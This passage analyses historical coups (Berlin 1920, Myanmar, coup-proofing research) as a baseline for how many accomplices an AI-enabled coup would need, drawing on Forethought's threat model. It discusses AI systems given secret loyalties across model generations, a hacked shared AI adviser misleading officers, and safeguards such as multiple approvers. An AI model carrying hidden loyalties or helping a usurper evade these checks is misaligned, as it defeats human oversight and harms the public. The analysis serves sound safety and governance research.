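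Relative to population, the forces in Berlin and Myanmar were about the same size. Berlin had about 1.9 million inhabitants within its boundaries of the time, so Ehrhardt's men came to 2.6 per 1,000. Myanmar's army had about 150,000 people in 2023, by the analyst Ye Myo Hein's estimate, in a country of about 54 million, or 2.8 per 1,000 and somewhat more with the police. Both forces were large enough to control a cooperative population but far too small to control a hostile one. Myanmar's army would have needed over a million people to reach 20 per 1,000. It dealt with the shortage by concentrating on the places that mattered most to it, and it began conscription in 2024.

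### Making a coup need more people

Quinlivan calls the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup "coup-proofing". In Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria he found five elements: giving sensitive posts to people with special loyalties, creating a second army, running several security agencies that watch the army and one another, encouraging professional skill in the regular army, and paying for it all. The second army has to be loyal enough and close enough to the capital to fight whichever unit moves first, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its National Guard between the capital and the regular army. Iraq had only one Republican Guard brigade when it went to war with Iran in 1980.

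A second army makes passive acceptance harder to get, because the plotters have to win over or defeat a force whose commanders do not answer to the same generals. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, the year Asad seized power, and he was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan also writes that this arrangement weakens the army, because units trained and placed to guard against each other fight less well against a foreign enemy.

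*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) is the most systematic test of counterbalancing, the practice of keeping armed units outside the regular army. It combines yearly data on countries' security forces with 16 case studies of coup attempts. The dataset De Bruin later published covers 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She found that attempts against counterbalanced regimes were less likely to succeed but no less frequent. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

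De Bruin tested two explanations for the lower success rate. Plotters could find it harder to coordinate because commanders of separate forces rarely meet, or members of the extra force might resist because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. The case studies of 12 failed coups and 4 successful ones mostly supported the second explanation, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book.

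In the two-officer game, the officer who preferred the government joined once he put his colleague's chance of joining above two thirds. If he expects the new regime to disband his unit, joining a successful coup might be worth only 0.25 to him instead of 1, and he then joins only if he puts that chance above 89 per cent. The plotters need the same number of officers as before, but each is much harder to convince.

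The rise in attempts can cancel this gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has an 8 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 4 per cent chance of falling. If a new presidential guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, his risk drops to 2.4 per cent. But if creating the guard also doubles the chance of an attempt in the following year, his risk that year is 4.8 per cent, higher than before. The example covers only the first year.

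De Bruin's results don't fit easily with Capozza's theory that plotters launch when their odds justify the risk. If that were the full explanation, a new guard should lead to fewer attempts, and those that went ahead should succeed about as often as before. The two may be compatible if the new force angers regular officers, who lose money and status to it. If their anger raises the prize b from 1 to about 2.3, an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success becomes worth making.

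De Bruin acknowledges she cannot rule out another possibility, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. This could explain the rise in attempts even if the new forces provoked nobody. It is less of a problem for her finding on success, since rulers in trouble should be easier to overthrow.

The type of force seems to matter too. In De Bruin's data, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba survived after creating paramilitary police, and Modibo Keita fell in Mali after creating a militia, but Nkrumah fell in Ghana after creating a presidential guard.

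The more serious drawback of armed counterweights is that they can help turn a coup attempt into a civil war. Coup attempts do not usually escalate this way, but De Bruin found that counterweights make it more likely because the plotters face a force willing to fight. She compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which became a civil war. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing reduced coups, but he expects it to encourage rebellion where a ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send loyal troops away from the capital.

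Researchers disagree about whether coup-proofing makes rulers safer in the long run. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became rarer but that the risk to a ruler stayed high however long he lasted, which suggests that coup-proofing only delays coups. It may also work against some plotters and not others. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best method of prevention depends on whether the threat comes from elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers.

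### Winning coalitions and conspirators

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is about the people a ruler must keep happy to stay in power. The selectorate, S, is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs. In a democracy W may be millions of voters, while in a military regime it may be a few dozen commanders and officials.

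The ruler can spend money on private rewards, which go only to the coalition, or on public goods such as roads and courts, which benefit everyone. Private rewards are cheap when the coalition (W) is small. Loyalty also depends on W relative to the size of the selectorate (S). If a challenger would pick his coalition afresh from the whole selectorate, a member who helps him has a W/S chance of a place in it. When W is 100 and S is 10,000, that chance is 1 per cent, and most members will stay loyal to avoid losing what they have. When W is 5,000, it is 50 per cent, and the ruler has to work harder to keep them.

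*Coups*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in November 2025, extends the theory to explain when a coup is likely. One of its three conditions is that the coalition is close to the size that leaves its members worst off, which happens with small or intermediate coalitions.

An invented formula shows why there is a worst size. Suppose each member receives 100/W in private rewards and public goods worth W/100.

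| Coalition size W | Private rewards per member | Public goods per member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

Members of the coalition of 100 could gain from a coup that shrank it to 10, which would make those who remained richer, or from one that widened it to 1,000, which would bring better government. Shrinking it is a gamble, because those left out would get only 0.1. If the ten winners were chosen at random from the 100, each member could expect 1.1, less than the 2 he has now. Even ignoring the risk that the coup failed, he would favour it only if he thought he had more than a 19 per cent chance of being among the ten.

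A winning coalition and a group of conspirators are different groups, even when they overlap. The conspirators are the people who knew about the plot beforehand, while the coalition is made up of the people whose support the ruler cannot lose afterwards. General Ankrah chaired Ghana's ruling council without having planned the coup. The Reichsbank's directors would have been in Kapp's coalition if he had managed to form one, but he had no need to tell them about the plot until he wanted their money.

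The size of the coalition is also a poor guide to how many conspirators a coup takes. A dozen officers can seize a state whose ruler needs the support of thousands. They then need that support themselves, unless they can change the institutions quickly enough to do without it.

### Necessary or merely convenient

The new rulers needed the cooperation of a unit or official if they would have fallen without it before they could find a replacement. By this test, they needed different groups at different times.

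| Who had to cooperate | Berlin, 1920 | Myanmar from 2021 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed units able to stop the coup at once | Stood aside | Under the plotters' command | Necessary from the first hour |
| Troops willing to use force afterwards | 5,000, still willing at the end | About 150,000 by 2023 | Necessary throughout |
| Central bank and paymasters | Refused | Under a new governor from the first day | Probably necessary within days or weeks |
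| Senior ministry officials | Mostly refused | Replaced or kept | Some necessary, many replaceable |
| Teachers, doctors and other public workers | Struck | Many struck for months or years | Mostly convenient in the short run |

The first row has the strongest support. In every successful coup described so far, the armed units that could have reversed it joined, stood aside or lost. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, add evidence from 77 mass uprisings against non-democratic rulers between 1945 and 2014, each with more than 50,000 participants or 3 per cent of the population. The military attempted a coup in 22 of these uprisings, when crowds had already made the ruler vulnerable, and succeeded every time.

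If each attempt had an even chance, 22 successes in a row would happen about once in four million tries, so these coups differed from ordinary ones. Koehler and Albrecht explain that top commanders, who can coordinate across units and get around counterbalancing, led most of them. These commanders also tend to wait for near-consensus, so most of the people who could have stopped a coup had agreed to it by the time it was announced. Large crowds helped, but the commanders usually removed the leader to save the regime from the crowds.

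The judgement on public workers is less certain. A strike by teachers alone would have done Kapp little harm, but 12 million people struck, stopping the trains, the telephones and much of Berlin's power and water. Even workers who could be replaced one by one can be impossible to replace all at once. Myanmar's strikers were a large minority of state employees in a mostly rural country, and the army had its own supplies, companies and communications. The junta also had years to hire replacements, whereas Kapp had no money by the end of his first week.

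How much cooperation the rulers need depends above all on whether the population resists. The invented army's 10,000 soldiers could police 5 million calm people at 2 soldiers per 1,000, but only 500,000 hostile people at 20 per 1,000. Its 1,800 active helpers alone could police 900,000 calm people or 90,000 hostile ones. The coup can succeed on the first morning while 8,000 soldiers stay in barracks, but if crowds fill the streets the following week, the new rulers need most of those soldiers to come out and fight.

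## The historical count as a baseline for AI safeguards

Kapp lost power because people he had not recruited refused to work for him, and Myanmar's generals lost much of their territory because they had too few soldiers to hold it. A ruler whose machines could type decrees, run the trains and patrol the streets would have neither problem. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford.

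### How AI could replace accomplices

The three researchers at Forethought start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to produce wealth, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that surpassed human experts, with robots to do the physical work, could replace these people and obey one person. The researchers therefore think that "a very small group, or just a single person" could stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

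One route is to build AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, without anyone deciding what they should do when an order is illegal. Such robots could replace the force that begins a coup, and similar systems in the ministries could replace the officials a new ruler needs afterwards.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for somebody else. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people help to develop a model such as GPT-5, so anyone who tampered with it would risk being noticed and reported. If AI did the developers' work, a company's chief executive could order each generation of systems to build a secret loyalty into the next, until a loyal system reached the army.

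A small group might also keep the most capable AI systems to itself. Davidson expects that a leading company could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI as good as the best human experts. An executive who diverted 1 per cent of the computing power would then have the equivalent of a million people planning how to seize power. These copies would replace the planners in the plotting core and, unlike human planners, might never inform on him.

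The people who could attempt such a coup are also more varied. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the threat to a country with an automated army could come from its rulers, the companies that built the systems, or foreign enemies, who could use a cyberattack to take control of its weapons. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires the perpetrators to belong to the state, which excludes foreign enemies and company executives. Past headcounts therefore describe plotters who started with different resources from some of the people AI safeguards are meant to stop.

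### What the argument takes from past coups

Forethought uses past coups mainly to show that a usurper does not need to control a whole army. It says coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, and takes much smaller examples from De Bruin's 2020 book: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

These examples are weaker than they look. The figure of 60 for Dahomey matches Ruth First's, which is unchecked. Forethought dates the Gabon coup to 1963 instead of 1964, and the coup fails the seven-day test. Ten soldiers could not have held Ghana for a week alone, so the figure of 10 must leave out others who joined or stood aside.

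Davidson uses Singh's theory to explain why small forces can win. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he says that a plotter with a tenth of the army could defeat a majority who prefer the government, as long as those soldiers don't know they are the majority. By the same reasoning, he thinks that if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough.

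In an automated version of the hypothetical army of 10,000, that would mean 1,000 loyal machines and 9,000 inactive ones. Passive acceptance would decide the outcome, as it often does among human soldiers. Officers stay in barracks because they can't tell who will win, but the machines would stay there because their designers had decided in advance to keep them out of politics as a precaution.

AI could also help plotters win over human officers. Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support. In the two-officer game, this would make each officer think his colleague more likely to join. By Singh's reasoning, the hack should work less well than a radio broadcast, because each officer receives the advice privately. It would work better if officers knew that their colleagues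 used the same adviser.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many human accomplices an AI-enabled coup would need. Forethought's "single person" is the limit that complete automation would allow, and isn't based on a count of past coups. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful coups in the second half of the twentieth century, but that total doesn't show how many people each one needed.

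### What three approvers would add

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. For example, it proposes that several people approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. It suggests a similar rule for AI research that somebody could use to insert secret loyalties.

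A simple way to judge such a rule is to count how many more willing people a usurper would have to recruit because of it. Suppose machines could do everything for him, and a new rule requires three people to approve his orders. He would then need four willing people, including himself, instead of one. Those three extra people are a large addition compared with the dozen he might have needed before AI, but a tiny one if he would have needed thousands.

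The invented army shows how much the answer depends on the layer. The table assumes that AI removes everyone but the usurper, then gives the share of those people the three approvers would restore.

| Baseline | People needed before AI | People AI removes | Share restored by three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting core | 12 | 11 | 27% |
| Everyone who acted in the first hours | 300 | 299 | 1% |
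| Everyone who had actively helped by the next day | 1,800 | 1,799 | 0.2% |

The rule restores about a quarter of what AI removed when measured against the core, but almost nothing against the opening force or the later joiners.

The historical figures show a similar spread. Successful military coups had plotting cores of 3 to 38 people, so three approvers would replace everyone AI removed in the smallest case and 8 per cent in the largest. The opening forces had 60 to 4,000 people, of whom three approvers would replace about 5 per cent in the smallest case and less than 0.1 per cent in the largest. Nobody has counted the officials a new ruler needs, but at Quinlivan's rate for an orderly population, a country of 5 million would need 10,000 police and soldiers alone, and three approvers would replace 0.03 per cent of them.

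Approvers who know what they are approving can also expose the plot. If each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, a figure again used only for illustration, the earlier formula gives a 1 − (1 − 0.1)^3, or 27 per cent, chance of exposure with three approvers, compared with 72 per cent for a core of 12 plotters. The rule therefore restores more than a third of the old risk of exposure with a quarter of the people, because the first few people add the most risk.

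Three approvers would be as likely to expose the plan as the 12 plotters if each approver had a 34 per cent chance of reporting it. That could be realistic, because plotters choose people they trust, whereas a law could require approval from people the usurper does not trust, such as a judge or an opposition legislator. But if the usurper can choose the approvers, as Louis-Napoléon and Yoon chose their ministers, the rule may give very little protection. If three such appointees each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a plan, it would stay secret 97 per cent of the time.

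The formula leaves out the approvers' power to refuse. If each independently refused half the time, all three would approve only one order in eight, even if none ever reported an order. But a usurper might deceive them. An approver in an office might believe a story about a terrorist attack, as the Turkish cadets said they had. He would be more like an uninformed soldier than a conspirator, and he might take longer than the soldiers to discover his mistake, because he would not see whom the order was aimed at. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch under human control, which he might be able to use once he found out.

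### Which layer to use

The plotting core is the right baseline for judging whether a safeguard would help expose a plot in advance. Replacing the 260 uninformed soldiers in the invented army with robots would leave the risk of a leak unchanged, because those soldiers knew of no plot to report. A usurper who must confide in three people still risks one of them revealing the plot, as past plotters did.

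However, people who know nothing in advance can still stop a coup once it starts. The colonel who held up the helicopters in Seoul helped stop that coup, and the officials and strikers who refused to work for Kapp helped stop his. Forethought describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. If machines replaced the helicopter crews and the colonel, three approvers in the capital could not replace all the people who might have hesitated.

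*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because AI systems will be faster and perhaps cheaper. It argues that if human disobedience is too risky to allow in systems that control dangerous weapons, people should question whether to build those systems. Its subject is broader than coups, but the competition it describes would favour a rule requiring three approvers over one that keeps hundreds of soldiers in place, because the approvers cost less and slow the army down less.

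Another danger of replacing many commanders with one AI system is that all the units become more likely to obey. In the earlier example, a ruler needed six commanders, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying, so the chance that all six would obey was 53 per cent. If copies of a single AI system ran all six units, they would probably make the same decision, and the chance would be about 90 per cent. With three systems that behaved independently, it would be 73 per cent. This is one reason to follow Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several providers. Forethought adds that the providers must not all rely on the same AI project to design their products, since that project could subvert all of the products.

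Davidson's hundreds of AI developers don't fit either layer. Someone inserting a secret loyalty would want to keep them ignorant, so they are not conspirators, but they might notice the tampering. If there are 300 of them and each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it, the tampering would stay hidden only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a plan that three approvers knew about. The real difference may be smaller, because developers who work on the same code are likely to miss the same things. Still, replacing 300 potential witnesses with three approvers would make tampering easier to hide, even though three looks like a reasonable number beside a core of 12.

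Some of Forethought's other proposals would restore the wider layers. One would keep the existing chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons. If each officer controlled 20 machines, a coup using 300 machines would need 15 officers to go along with it on the night. A more speculative proposal would ban AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers. If the ban held, a usurper facing crowds would need about as many willing soldiers as before.

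### Objections to the comparison

Most of the successful coups with the smallest forces took place in countries with tiny armies, but Forethought is especially worried about the United States, which has had no successful coup to count. Davidson accepts that mature democracies have been robust against military coups. He told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president would get little help from them in a coup.

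Estimates of how many soldiers a coup in the United States would need vary widely when scaled up from other countries. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops. If a coup there needed the same number of soldiers as Kotoka's opening force in Ghana, it would take 500 or 600. If it needed the same share of its troops, it would take 65,000 to 78,000, and Davidson's one-tenth would be 130,000. There is no good way to choose between these figures from the historical record.

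This uncertainty makes the baseline less useful but does not reduce the concern about AI. If a coup in a rich democracy needs many more willing people than one in 1960s Ghana, automation could remove a much bigger obstacle, and three approvers would restore a smaller share of it. But the loyalty to the law that makes a coup harder there might also make each approver more likely to refuse or report an illegal order, so three approvers could provide more protection than their number suggests.

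Self-coups such as South Korea's, with its core of 3 to 7 people and opening force of 4,749, may be a better guide to rich democracies. Davidson also considers elected leaders the more plausible threat, even without AI. But he uses "executive coup" broadly enough to include the gradual removal of checks and balances in Hungary and Venezuela. Leaders who take years to do this need votes, friendly judges and a loyal party, so the figures from South Korea's one-night attempt are little help in estimating how many people they need.

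Another objection is that position matters more than number. In Capozza's model, five officers near the capital could outweigh the other 195, and three approvers chosen at random from the same army would probably include none of the five. But position could also help approvers. If autonomous weapons could not move without a judge's approval, the judge would have a power that the deputies who voted to depose Louis-Napoléon lacked, and the judge's refusal could matter more than the refusal of several hundred soldiers.

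An approver's power lasts only as long as the usurper cannot get around it. Yoon's plan bypassed his most senior officers, and a ruler might replace an approver or have engineers remove the rule requiring approval. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that they should still help. A government cannot change the terms of service of the AI systems it buys without the supplier's agreement, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up.

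The launch threshold from the coordination models shows how a modest safeguard could stop an opportunist. Suppose he will act only if his chance of success is at least 50 per cent, and his plan has a 55 per cent chance. Adding three approvers who each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan would reduce that to about 40 per cent, and he would not try. Someone more reckless, who would act on a 25 per cent chance, would still go ahead.

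The argument also assumes that AI will replace human cooperation almost completely. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risk depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed, that full automation would not happen overnight, and that robots needed significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. If machines could do only 80 per cent of the work of the invented army's first 300 participants, 60 people would still have to take part, and their refusal might matter more than any approver's. But the whole force in Dahomey reportedly numbered 60, so partial automation could shrink a large coup to a size that has succeeded before, at least against a small army.

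AI systems might also refuse. Forethought does not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. A system that reliably rejected illegal orders could be a better check than Singh's officers, who join whichever side they expect to win. But Forethought warns that AI systems may have less context than humans and be easier to fool, and that a leader could use AI to search for a legal argument that persuades them. An argument that worked on one copy would probably work on the rest.

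Replacing the cooperation that rulers need after the first day would require the most automation. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it, and that powerful AI might let such a regime replace people who refused to cooperate. Forethought similarly expects AI workers to make strikes less effective. But to survive the general strike of 1920, Kapp would have needed substitutes for many of the 12 million strikers, including those who ran trains and power stations.

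Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because AI companies understand it well and have much to gain from automating it. Like AI research, planning a coup doesn't require robots, so the number of conspirators a usurper needs could fall years before the number of soldiers and workers does. During those years, approvers and auditors inside AI companies would be standing in for people whose jobs machines had already taken, while the army and the civil service could still refuse much as they did in Berlin.
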